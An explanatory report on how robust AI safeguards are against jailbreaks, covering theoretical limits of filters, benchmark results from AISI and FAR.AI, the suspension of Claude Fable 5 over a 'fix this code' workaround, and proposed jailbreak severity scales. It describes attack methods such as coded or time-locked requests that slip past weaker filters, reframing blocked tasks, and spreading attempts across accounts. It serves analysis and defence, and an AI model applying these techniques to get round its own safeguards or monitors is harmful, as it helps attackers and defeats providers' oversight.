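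The proof requires the bad part to have some weight to begin with, to differ consistently from the good part, and to behave badly whatever the prompt. Nobody can separate a real model into these parts to check this, so the researchers fine-tuned a separate, disagreeable model to stand in for the bad part. The theorem wouldn't apply to a behaviour that training had removed completely. It also concerns how a model behaves, not what it has learned, so a prompt can't bring out a formula that the model never learned and can't work out.

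Glukhov and colleagues proved that a filter that sees only a model's output can't catch every forbidden answer without blocking everything. The proof assumes that the model can reliably apply any code the user describes. Two sisters can agree that "the roses need watering" means "Dad has found out about the car", and nobody else reading the message will notice. In the same way, any innocent-looking output might be a forbidden answer in a code the filter doesn't know. The proof doesn't cover filters that also read the user's instructions, which might spot the code being set up.

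They also argue that no filter can reliably judge what every possible program will do, because a classic theorem in computer science rules out any general method. Strictly, the theorem applies only to idealised computers with unlimited memory, but antivirus companies still find the problem very hard on real computers.

The most careful of these results concerns filters weaker than the model they protect. Most filters are weaker, because running a second model of the same size on every request would be expensive. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, use a cryptographic device called a time-lock puzzle. Its maker can set it quickly using two secret prime numbers. Anyone else has to solve it by squaring a number over and over, and using more computers at once doesn't speed this up. A request locked in the puzzle looks random to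 a filter that lacks the time to solve it, but a slower, more powerful model could open it.

They prove that, if such puzzles exist, there are models for which no filter significantly faster than the model can tell some harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof doesn't cover every model. It relies on one constructed to look for hidden puzzles and obey what it finds, and they admit that its behaviour may be contrived. They also prove a version for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing time than the model, but for that proof they construct the standard of harm as well as the model. They motivate the work with a more realistic example, a long business plan that cuts costs by quietly excluding certain kinds of customer, which a reviewer could easily miss.

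Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) presents this as true of any system built on filters, which goes further than the theorem. The weakness has also appeared in practice. The article describes an October 2025 experiment in which researchers got requests past the filters of several public chatbots by disguising them so that only the larger model could decode them. The proof doesn't cover filters that can read the model's internal activity, so it doesn't rule out defenses that use that signal. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) extends this kind of analysis to the usual combination of limited filters and training that makes bad outputs rare but not impossible.

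Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), makes the broadest claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025). Vassilev criticises the earlier proofs for relying on strong assumptions and offers one that assumes only that AI systems compute. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem (no fixed set of rules can prove every truth of arithmetic) to argue that no finite set of guardrails can stop every harmful prompt. The conclusion is plausible, but the argument has a gap because its unprovable truths concern how short a program could produce a given prompt, not whether the prompt is harmful. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would also stop every harmful one, so any such theorem must also require that the guardrails leave the system useful.

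None of these results establishes how much effort it takes to jailbreak a real, well-defended service. Knowing that a combination lock has a code doesn't help a thief estimate how long it will take to find. Wolf and colleagues' method for building prompts relies on a badly behaved copy of the model, which someone attacking a hosted model usually won't have. Ball's disguised prompts are easy to make, but the model they target is designed to obey them. In its June 2026 announcement of Vassilev's proof, NIST notes that the proof doesn't give attackers a method, and Vassilev says the aim is to make new jailbreaks require more resources than attackers have. That aim is compatible with all of the theorems, and the best-defended hosted models now take more resources to jailbreak than they used to.

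### What happens when people keep trying

A jailbreak that rarely works may still be useful to someone who can try it many times. The earlier formula for ten independent attempts, 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰, works for any number of attempts if the exponent is changed to match. With a success rate *p* of 0.001, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%, and it rises to about 95% with 3,000 attempts. A safeguard that stops 99.9% of attempts is therefore likely to fail at least once if a program can send thousands of them overnight.

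Real attempts to jailbreak a model aren't independent, because people can switch to a different trick when one fails. Not repeating failed attempts improves the odds, as with a three-digit suitcase lock. Someone who guesses codes at random without keeping track of them has a 63% chance of opening the lock in 1,000 guesses, while someone who tries the codes in order is certain to open it. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, even the best single method failed on some of the 32 requests, but at least one method worked on each.

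Dependence between attempts can also work against the attacker. Chat models usually choose their words with some randomness, but Wei and colleagues switched most of it off for their main tests, so sending the same prompt again would mostly produce the same reply. If a jailbreak has a 0.1% success rate because it always works on one request in a thousand and never on the rest, repeating it would not help someone who wants an answer to one of the other 999. Repetition is more dangerous when the randomness is left on. Qi and colleagues got harmful answers to 55% of their test requests from Llama 2's chat version just by sampling replies under varied settings. Deeper refusal training cut that to 11%.

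A failed jailbreak attempt can make the next one in the same conversation harder. The model's refusal becomes part of the text it is continuing, and Wolf and colleagues show that the user then needs a longer prompt to overcome it. The user can avoid this by starting a new conversation.

Bans change the calculation more. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of succeeding and a separate 1% chance of getting the account closed. The chance of succeeding before the ban is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.01), or about 9%, however many attempts the user had planned. Ten accounts would raise it to about 61%, so the number of attempts matters less than the number of accounts. This is one reason stolen logins like those in the Storm-2139 case are valuable, and why a provider gains from making new accounts hard to get. A provider that notices a trick in one account can also block it in all of them. Someone running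 a downloaded model faces neither bans nor repairs, and can keep trying for as long as they can pay for the electricity.

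## How well do the best-defended hosted models hold up?

The best-defended hosted models now withstand the jailbreaks that circulate in public, at least for requests about weapons or cyberattacks. But skilled testers with enough time have usually managed to jailbreak them. Other hosted models from large companies are far easier to jailbreak, mostly because their developers have put less work into defending them.

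### One request, several layers

Suppose someone asks Claude Fable 5 to write ransomware, which locks a victim's files so the attacker can demand money. The person says it is homework for a programming course.

A safety classifier checks the request first. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four groups and puts ransomware in the worst, "prohibited use", where it intends the classifiers to block everything. If the classifier catches the request, a less capable model answers instead of Fable 5. If the homework story gets past the classifier, Fable 5 may still refuse because of its refusal training. If the model complies, a classifier checks its answer and can stop it.

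The user can try to get past that last check by asking for the answer in a code. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, recommend that providers also monitor the model's reasoning, the working notes that many models write before they answer. These notes may reveal in plain language what the coded answer contains. They also recommend classifiers that analyze the model's internal activity. Such classifiers are often harder to evade than filters that check only text.

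If he gets his program anyway, the provider can still catch him later, close his account and train the classifier on his trick. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic to the model for 30 days, including traffic from businesses, to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many requests. It has since relaxed this rule. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, eligible customers can use that later version with no data retention until a new system is ready to keep the records in storage the customer controls, so there is presumably much less to review in the meantime.

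If three layers of defense each missed one disguised request in ten, and their failures were unrelated, one in a thousand would get past all three. The real figure would be higher, because a disguise that fools one layer is more likely to fool the next.

Anthropic's second group, "high-risk dual use", includes work that professional security testers do, such as breaking into networks and writing programs that exploit software flaws. The company also blocks these requests in Fable 5, because a classifier can't distinguish a tester from a criminal.

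Testers can ask for the less restricted Mythos instead. Organisations apply through one programme for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Enterprise customers outside the cybersecurity programme can still use Mythos 5.2 to find flaws in code, through a scanning product that doesn't let them make arbitrary requests of the model.

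### What the safety margin costs

A classifier scores each request for how harmful it looks, and the provider blocks requests that score above a threshold it chooses. In an invented example, a provider receives 100,000 requests about computer security in a day, and 100 of them come from people planning an attack. The classifier scores each request from 0 to 100.

| The provider blocks scores above | Harmful requests missed (of 100) | Harmless requests blocked (of 99,900) |
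|---|---|---|
| 80 | 30 | 500 |
| 50 | 10 | 3,000 |
| 20 | 2 | 12,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 80 to 50 stops 20 more harmful requests and blocks 2,500 more harmless ones, or 125 for each harmful request stopped. Lowering it again to 20 stops only eight more harmful requests and blocks another 9,000 harmless ones, or 1,125 for each. Whether the second reduction is worth it depends on how much damage those eight requests would do.

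The extra harmless requests that a provider chooses to block are its safety margin, which also makes jailbreaking harder. If a request for malicious software would normally score 95 and a clever disguise cuts that to 60, the request gets past a blocking threshold of 80 but not one of 50. At the lower threshold, the attacker needs a better disguise.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. At launch, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct blocks, so the share of sessions with a wrongful block was lower still. Biologists were blocked far more often than the average user, because Anthropic launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes how a journalist set off the filter by asking "What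 is protein?"

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz defends this trade-off in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. He argues that Anthropic wasn't going to release the model without these safeguards, so users who got the weaker model 5% of the time would otherwise have got it 100% of the time. This is a good argument for most customers, but a weaker one for virologists, whose requests are more likely to go to the weaker model.

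Anthropic has since reduced the number of blocks several times. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should catch, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and retrained the classifier on new examples based on the new rules. Biology blocks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Fable 5.1 then wrongly blocked 60% fewer cybersecurity requests, and in early testing Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks of all kinds than 5.1.

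Part of the fall in blocks with Fable 5.1 came from a change of policy rather than more accurate classifiers. Anthropic now lets people use the model to find software flaws, though not to write programs that exploit them. A provider can always reduce blocks by allowing more, so it is right to check that the safeguards are still as robust. Anthropic says those on Fable 5.2 are as robust as those on 5.1, but this is the company's own judgement.

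### From ten minutes to seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than 30 leading models since November 2023. Its staff pose as attackers and try to get past the safeguards, often in partnership with the model's developer. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, AISI says it found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. The answers these jailbreaks produced were nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

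The time needed to jailbreak a model varied widely. AISI compares two leading models released six months apart, testing both with requests for help with biological weapons. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply an already public jailbreak on the earlier model, but more than seven hours to invent a new one for the later model. The widely quoted 40-fold increase in effort comes from this comparison.

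The comparison covers only two models in one of the most heavily defended subjects, so it doesn't show a trend for the industry. The seven hours were spent inventing a jailbreak, while the ten minutes were spent looking one up. If someone had published the second jailbreak, the next person might also have needed only minutes, until the company fixed it. On the other hand, AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its experts to develop a similar attack. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that getting a model to comply doesn't show that its answer was accurate or that a novice could use it.

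Progress elsewhere was less consistent, and some very recent models still fell to basic public jailbreaks. Even the well-defended models were often much easier to jailbreak on subjects other than biology, and they answered some harmful requests without a jailbreak. More capable models weren't noticeably better at resisting attacks either. When AISI compared models' scores on a hard science exam with their robustness to attacks in a public contest, the exam scores explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). AISI concluded that the strength of a model's safeguards depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

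The companies with the best defences began deploying them in 2025. Anthropic tested its new classifiers against thousands of hours of attacks before adding them to Claude Opus 4 in May, and OpenAI put several layers of defences on ChatGPT Agent in July. But in February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Anthropic's figures for Fable 5, from June 2026, suggest that jailbreaking has continued to get harder. People competing for bounties spent more than 1,000 hours on the model without finding a universal jailbreak. Outside red teams that tried to get it to carry out long hacking tasks hadn't found one either, though AISI made progress towards one in a brief initial test. Another outside tester sent single requests for help with cyberattacks, both plainly and with 30 public jailbreaks, and the model complied with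 none of them.

Anthropic also ran an automated attacker that had 400 turns to get help with a short hacking task and could go back and try again whenever the safeguards blocked it. Fable 5 resisted better than earlier models. The attacker seems to have succeeded sometimes, because Anthropic says only that it has seen no successful jailbreaks on more complex and realistic tasks.

A thousand hours of bounty hunting is not 140 times as demanding a test as seven hours of work by an AISI expert, because many bounty hunters are less skilled and they may repeat one another's failures. AISI's quick progress is probably more informative, and it suggests that a good team could have found a universal jailbreak.

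People also found more limited ways around the safeguards almost immediately. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers one claim from the week of the launch, which Anthropic said wasn't a real jailbreak. Another claim, from researchers at Amazon, led to the model's temporary withdrawal.

### FAR.AI's comparison of four companies

Most published tests cover one company's models, or don't name the models. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI ran the same attacks on the leading models of four companies: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5.

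Timm and colleagues collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly from research papers, code repositories and online forums, along with a few of their own. Of these, 23 can carry a harmful request by themselves, for example by placing it in a story. The other 44 strengthen the request, disguise it or follow up on the model's first answer. The team adapted public techniques instead of copying them word for word, because companies quickly block prompts that circulate. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways, so the team tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer put together.

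They wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and cyberattacks. Half were technical requests with little or no innocent use, and outside experts reviewed these. The other half stated a harmful aim more openly.

Trying every combination on every request would have cost too much, so the team first tried each combination on eight requests in an area and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. The team tried the rest on 24 new requests and kept those that worked on at least half. It then tried these on all 72 requests and counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 54, or 75%.

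| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Above about $14,000, if one exists |

The expert hadn't tailored the combinations to any model, so someone who did would probably find more. The previous Anthropic and OpenAI models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, also had no universal jailbreaks in this test.

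The $58 is what Timm and colleagues spent on random attacks against Grok 4.5 divided by the 63 jailbreaks they found. This understates what an attacker would spend to find just one, because many of the 63 were variations on the same idea. Allowing for this, they estimated that an attacker would spend between $102 and $206 on Grok 4.5, depending on the area, and between $307 and $581 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are still very small sums.

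They also don't apply to biology, where the team found no universal jailbreak for either model. FAR.AI's full results contradict its statement in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain it tested. Grok had improved in biology, since the expert's combinations had included ten universal jailbreaks in that domain for the previous version, Grok 4.3.

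The $14,000 is a minimum expected cost of jailbreaking Fable 5, not the actual price. The team calculated it from a statistical limit on how often attacks succeed. If none of 1,000 randomly chosen combinations works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in every 1,000 would. The figure therefore depends partly on how long the team searched, and they give the same $14,200 for Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro in biology. It also applies only to someone using the same 67 techniques.

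The judging may also be a weakness. An AI model assessed whether each answer complied, was relevant, and contained enough of the harmful detail the team had listed for that request. On 600 answers that people had also labelled, it agreed with them 89% of the time. It wrongly called 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks successful and missed 23.6% of the real ones. A jailbreak that worked on 90% of requests would therefore score only about 69% on average and miss the 75% bar, so the counts for Grok and Gemini are probably too low. The zero counts look more reliable, because people checked 100 answers from each of GPT-5.5 and an earlier Claude model and, after review, found no successful jailbreaks.

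FAR.AI left out the strongest kind of attack, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the prompt based on the model's responses. Timm and colleagues say such attacks can be particularly effective against well-defended models but would have cost too much to run on this scale. AISI's automated technique, one of their examples, is a good reason not to conclude that no universal jailbreak exists just because the test found none. The test also covered only chat, without asking the models to carry out tasks, and it didn't check whether the answers were correct or useful.

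The costs include only the provider's charges for using the model. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, and they leave out the attacker's time and the risk of a ban. An ordinary customer who sent a company thousands of requests about nerve agents might well lose the account before finding anything. For most people, these figures therefore understate what an attack would take, even on Grok.

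### The newest models

All four companies have since released newer models, so FAR.AI's ranking may be out of date. The evidence on the newest models is more limited. For Fable 5.2, there is Anthropic's statement that its safeguards are as robust as before.

On 1 December 2026, the security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with 17 tests of AI safety. It funds the tracker itself and also does private testing for AI companies, but says it has full editorial control over what it publishes. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure, which fits AISI's experience that persistence helps attackers.

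The tracker's headline numbers measure prompt injection and cheating, not how well models resist a user who wants help with a weapon. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4 did best at resisting prompt injection, following an attacker's hidden instructions within 15 attacks only 2.3% and 2.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was the least likely to cheat on its tasks. It would be especially risky to infer from Gemini 4's ability to ignore instructions hidden in a web page that Google has fixed the weaknesses FAR.AI found in Gemini 3.1 Pro.

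### Why success rates from different papers don't compare

You can't tell whether models are getting safer by comparing attack success rates from different papers. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show why in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tried eight kinds of jailbreak on three small open-weight models, using the same 50 harmful requests, and judged the answers in three ways.

The simplest judge counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a success. By that measure, translating requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic was the most successful of the eight jailbreaks, at 96%. Its success rate fell to 63% when scored by a classifier trained on human preferences, and to 2.7%, the lowest of the eight, when scored by a larger AI model that checked whether the answers were specific and convincing. Of 50 answers the researchers examined from one model, 31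 neither refused nor helped, but only translated the request back into English.

No judge was always the strictest. A jailbreak that wraps the request in layers of science fiction had a 0% success rate when the trained classifier judged the answers and 37% when the larger model did. We can't tell which was right without people checking the individual answers.

The number of attempts matters just as much. On one model, a method that keeps rewording the request beat the science-fiction method by 32 percentage points. When the researchers limited both methods to five answers per request, which also meant cutting the rewording method from five lines of attack to one, it lost by 50 points. They also sent Llama 2 each request 100 times without a jailbreak. Every request succeeded at least once according to the refusal-phrase judge, and half did according to the larger model.

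More attempts also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless answers and its errors are independent, it has about an 87% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless answers (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). A paper that counts a request as jailbroken after one flagged answer in 100 attempts could report a success rate of about 87% for a model that never gave a harmful answer.

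FAR.AI's comparison is more useful than most because all four models faced the same attacks and the same judge. But a low rate could just mean that a model refuses nearly everything. Scale AI's *Fortress* addresses this by pairing each of its more than 1,000 expert-written harmful prompts with a similar harmless one. Each model gets one score for the harm it allows and another for the harmless requests it refuses.

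### Does the cost stop most people?

Some people conclude from these tests that every model can be broken. Others conclude that the best ones are now hard enough to break that most people won't manage it. Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, has given support to both views. Five days after FAR.AI reported that two models had resisted all 1,500 of its attacks, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI companies' safeguards are not robust, because researchers consistently find ways around them. Yet *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with him about the leaderboard, introduces him as someone who was pessimistic about such defences until recently.

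The two views are compatible, and the second is more useful for judging risk. Anthropic says it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely, and aims to make them take enough time and effort that it can catch them before anyone uses them at scale. For biological weapons and serious hacking, Anthropic and OpenAI seem to have made jailbreaks too slow and difficult for the curious amateurs who make up most jailbreakers, and probably for many criminals, who could more easily go elsewhere.

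An organised group, such as a government weapons programme or a successful ransomware gang, could easily afford a few weeks of an expert's time or several times $14,000. It could also try to pass the provider's vetting or steal the login of someone who already has. If either worked, it wouldn't need a jailbreak.

Whoever finds a jailbreak first also does most of the hard work. If that person posts it online, everyone else can use it without repeating that work until the provider blocks it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it, so how long it works depends largely on how soon they hear. A jailbreak kept secret may last longer, but fewer people can use it.

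Someone who fails with Fable 5 can try Grok 4.5 or a stripped model, so strong safeguards on Fable 5 mainly prevent harm that those models couldn't assist equally well. AISI accepts this but still argues for strong safeguards on the most capable models, because they give defenders time to prepare, using the same ability, before a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available. AISI calls this period an "adaptation buffer". It may be short, since the cost of building a model with any given ability has historically fallen quickly.

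There is also least reason for optimism about the most ordinary crimes. Companies have built their strongest defences around a few subjects where one successful jailbreak could be catastrophic. Anthropic's list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should catch leaves out fraud and scams that involve no malicious software, although other safeguards may cover some of them. A request for a fake bank letter may therefore never trigger the defences that held up so well in these tests.

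## When is a jailbreak serious enough to withdraw a model?

In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 three days after its release because of a jailbreak that officials considered a threat to national security and Anthropic considered trivial. The two sides had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity, and the AI industry has since proposed two scales.

### The suspension of Fable 5

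Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June and gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, to its trusted partners. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to the company as saying that Anthropic had notified the government several times beforehand and that nobody had objected.

Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around one of Fable 5's restrictions. They gave the model open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. It refused to "review the code for security issues" but complied when they asked it to "fix this code", and its fixes revealed where the flaws were. In several manual steps, the researchers then turned its output into scripts for testing the fixes.

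This description comes from *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, published by Luta Security, the company she runs. She read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

Amazon called administration officials on the Thursday evening, and at least five other companies called them that night or the next morning, according to Axios. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also discussed the jailbreak with the White House by phone. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals from using either model.

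Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the order required a licence to distribute the technology. *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office to the Commerce Secretary, called this a significant new use of export powers. US rules count giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut everyone off by about 10 p.m.

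On 26 June the government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new safety classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" it, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, and computing power to test them. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result as a fragile truce.

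### Two accounts of one Friday

Both sides agree on the dates but not on how the talks failed. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, gave the administration's version on X the next day. He said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks argued that a jailbreak that gives access to a cyberweapon is serious by definition, and that Anthropic itself had lobbied for the government to regulate Mythos as a cyberweapon.

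An Anthropic source told Axios that the government phoned at 1 p.m. on Friday, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and wouldn't explain what the threat was. An administration official said the two sides had already talked for hours that morning. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because if a company responds to an ultimatum by asking for details instead of complying, an impatient official might call that a refusal. But the accounts all come from interested parties, several of them anonymous.

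Anthropic also had some knowledge of the technique. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening, the company complained that officials had given it only verbal evidence. But it described the technique accurately and had already reviewed a report that it believed was behind the order.

The government may have had other reasons for the suspension. A source told the news site Semafor that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says officials never raised this when discussing the jailbreak. Anthropic was also suing the Pentagon over the use of its models in autonomous weapons. Sacks denied any connection with such disputes. If either was part of the reason, the suspension is weaker evidence of how serious officials thought the jailbreak was.

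### Whether the jailbreak added anything

Anthropic's main defence was that Amazon's technique gave nobody a new ability. In the company's tests, the less capable models Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws as those in the report. Every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a strong interest in getting its product back. It also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

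Moussouris went further and denied that the technique was a jailbreak. Defenders find flaws, fix them and test the fixes every day, and she argued that nobody could stop a model from doing this without making it worse at defence. Willison (2026) quotes her telling The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her.

About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. According to SC Media, they described Mythos-class models as "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws. Moussouris believed she was the only outside expert who had read Amazon's report, so the other signers probably weren't judging the jailbreak itself. But they did know what other models could do, which is what Anthropic's defence depends on.

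This defence has a gap. Amazon used flaws that were already public or that its researchers had planted. Weaker models could find those too, so the answers in the report gave an attacker little or no uplift. But the tests don't show how Fable 5 would have responded to "fix this code" if the code had contained a subtle flaw that nobody knew about. Anthropic specifically wants to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't, and it doesn't mention trying the phrase on harder code in its account of the tests.

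The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* makes the best case for the government. Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release publicly without safeguards, so officials might reasonably step in if people could easily get past those safeguards. The principle is sound, but Amazon's report is weak evidence that people could reach the dangerous abilities. In *The Once And Future Fable #2*, Zvi Mowshowitz also doubts the government's case, but he warns against assuming that Anthropic will be right next time.

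Moussouris had predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would only weaken the model for defenders. She was partly right, since the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. If an attacker could get the same help from a weaker model, those extra blocks probably added very little safety. CyberScoop reports that Christopher Padilla, who oversaw export controls under George W. Bush, welcomed the end of the restrictions but wrote on LinkedIn that the affair showed the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

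### Scoring a jailbreak

In July Anthropic published a draft scale for rating jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* notes that the model for it was the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Anthropic's scale runs from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"), and each level is meant to be several times worse than the one below. The level depends on four criteria:

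- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if someone misuses it.
- **Breadth** is how many targets, tasks or kinds of attack the same technique works on. A technique that works on only one software flaw scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with AI models someone needs to turn the technique into a working attack, once they know it.
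- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A public one gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher is keeping secret, scores 0.

The total score sets a minimum level. Anthropic can raise that level, for example if no quick fix exists, but can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0.

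The Fable 5 case would have depended on that exception. "Fix this code" has appeared in the press, so it would now get the maximum score for discoverability. But if Anthropic is right that weaker models give the same help, the capability gain is zero and the other scores don't count. Sacks would presumably have scored the gain much higher, so the scale wouldn't have settled the dispute, but it would have shown that the dispute was about capability gain.

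In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google DeepMind, released version 1.0 of a very similar scale, the Jailbreak Rating Framework. It also covers only cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

| Criterion | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | About as capable as the model with no safeguards |
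| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without a redesign |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly skilled person to steer it | A novice can start an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

Capability gain and scope measure severity, and the other two criteria measure likelihood. The total gives a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how low or high the rating can be, so a jailbreak that adds nothing can't get a high rating just because it is easy. For example, criminals can already pay someone to flood a website with traffic until it crashes. A jailbreak that gets a model to do this scores 0 for capability gain, unless the attack is better than the ones on sale. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak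 with a score of 0 may still do harm, and that companies should deal with it under their ordinary policies.

The two ends of the capability-gain score seem to use different comparisons. A score of 0 is based on comparing the jailbroken model with everything else available, while a 3 is based on comparing it with the same model without safeguards. A complete jailbreak of a mediocre model fits both descriptions. The Forum presumably means such a case to score 0, but testing should expose this sort of ambiguity. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the framework before then.

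Neither scale has a level at which a company should withdraw its model. Kumari explains that the Forum's scale is for deciding which jailbreaks to fix first. Anthropic promises to start adding preliminary protections against the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to cripple a power grid, as soon as it confirms their severity. The provider of a hosted model can usually take a smaller step than withdrawal, such as blocking a whole subject or restricting it to vetted customers. Withdrawal makes the most sense when a jailbreak gives attackers a large new ability and no narrower block would stop them. On the public evidence, the Fable 5 case wasn't close to meeting those conditions, although the government may know things it hasn't published.

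### When the public tools catch up

The Log4Shell flaw, found in logging software built into a huge number of other programs, shows how much these ratings depend on the date. A jailbreak that found it in December 2021 would score 0 for breadth, because Log4Shell is a single flaw, but the capability gain would be large. Anthropic could also raise the final level, because a new critical flaw in widely used software can be dangerous enough on its own. Now that public tools can find Log4Shell too, the same jailbreak would get CJS-0, even though the model's safeguards wouldn't have improved.

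This moving baseline makes sense for deciding whether to withdraw one model. Taking Fable 5 offline doesn't stop someone who can get the same help from Kimi K2.7, whose public weights nobody can recall. The baseline works less well for deciding how good a company's safeguards should be. If severity means only what a jailbreak adds to the help already available, a company can make its competitors' jailbreaks look less serious by releasing a strong model with poor safeguards.

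Suppose the same jailbreak works on two companies' hosted models, which are equally capable and better at hacking than anything else available. If each company counts the other's jailbroken model as an existing tool, both can score the jailbreak's capability gain as zero. Neither then has much reason to fix it, although fixing both models would take this hacking ability away from attackers. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources" but doesn't specify whether a rival's jailbroken model counts.

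The bug-bounty programme 0DIN takes nearly the opposite approach. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a jailbreak a score out of 10 with this formula:

Score = 10 × (0.25*V* + 0.15*M* + 0.30*R* + 0.30*F*)

*V* is the share of AI companies affected, *M* the share of models, *R* the share of forbidden subjects the technique can be adapted to, and *F* the average quality of the output. A jailbreak that affects three of five companies and seven of ten models, adapts to two of three subjects and has an average quality of 80% scores 6.95. Extending it to the other two companies would add a full point with nothing else changed, which gives companies a reason to fix shared weaknesses. The formula doesn't account for whether an attacker could have got the same help without a jailbreak.

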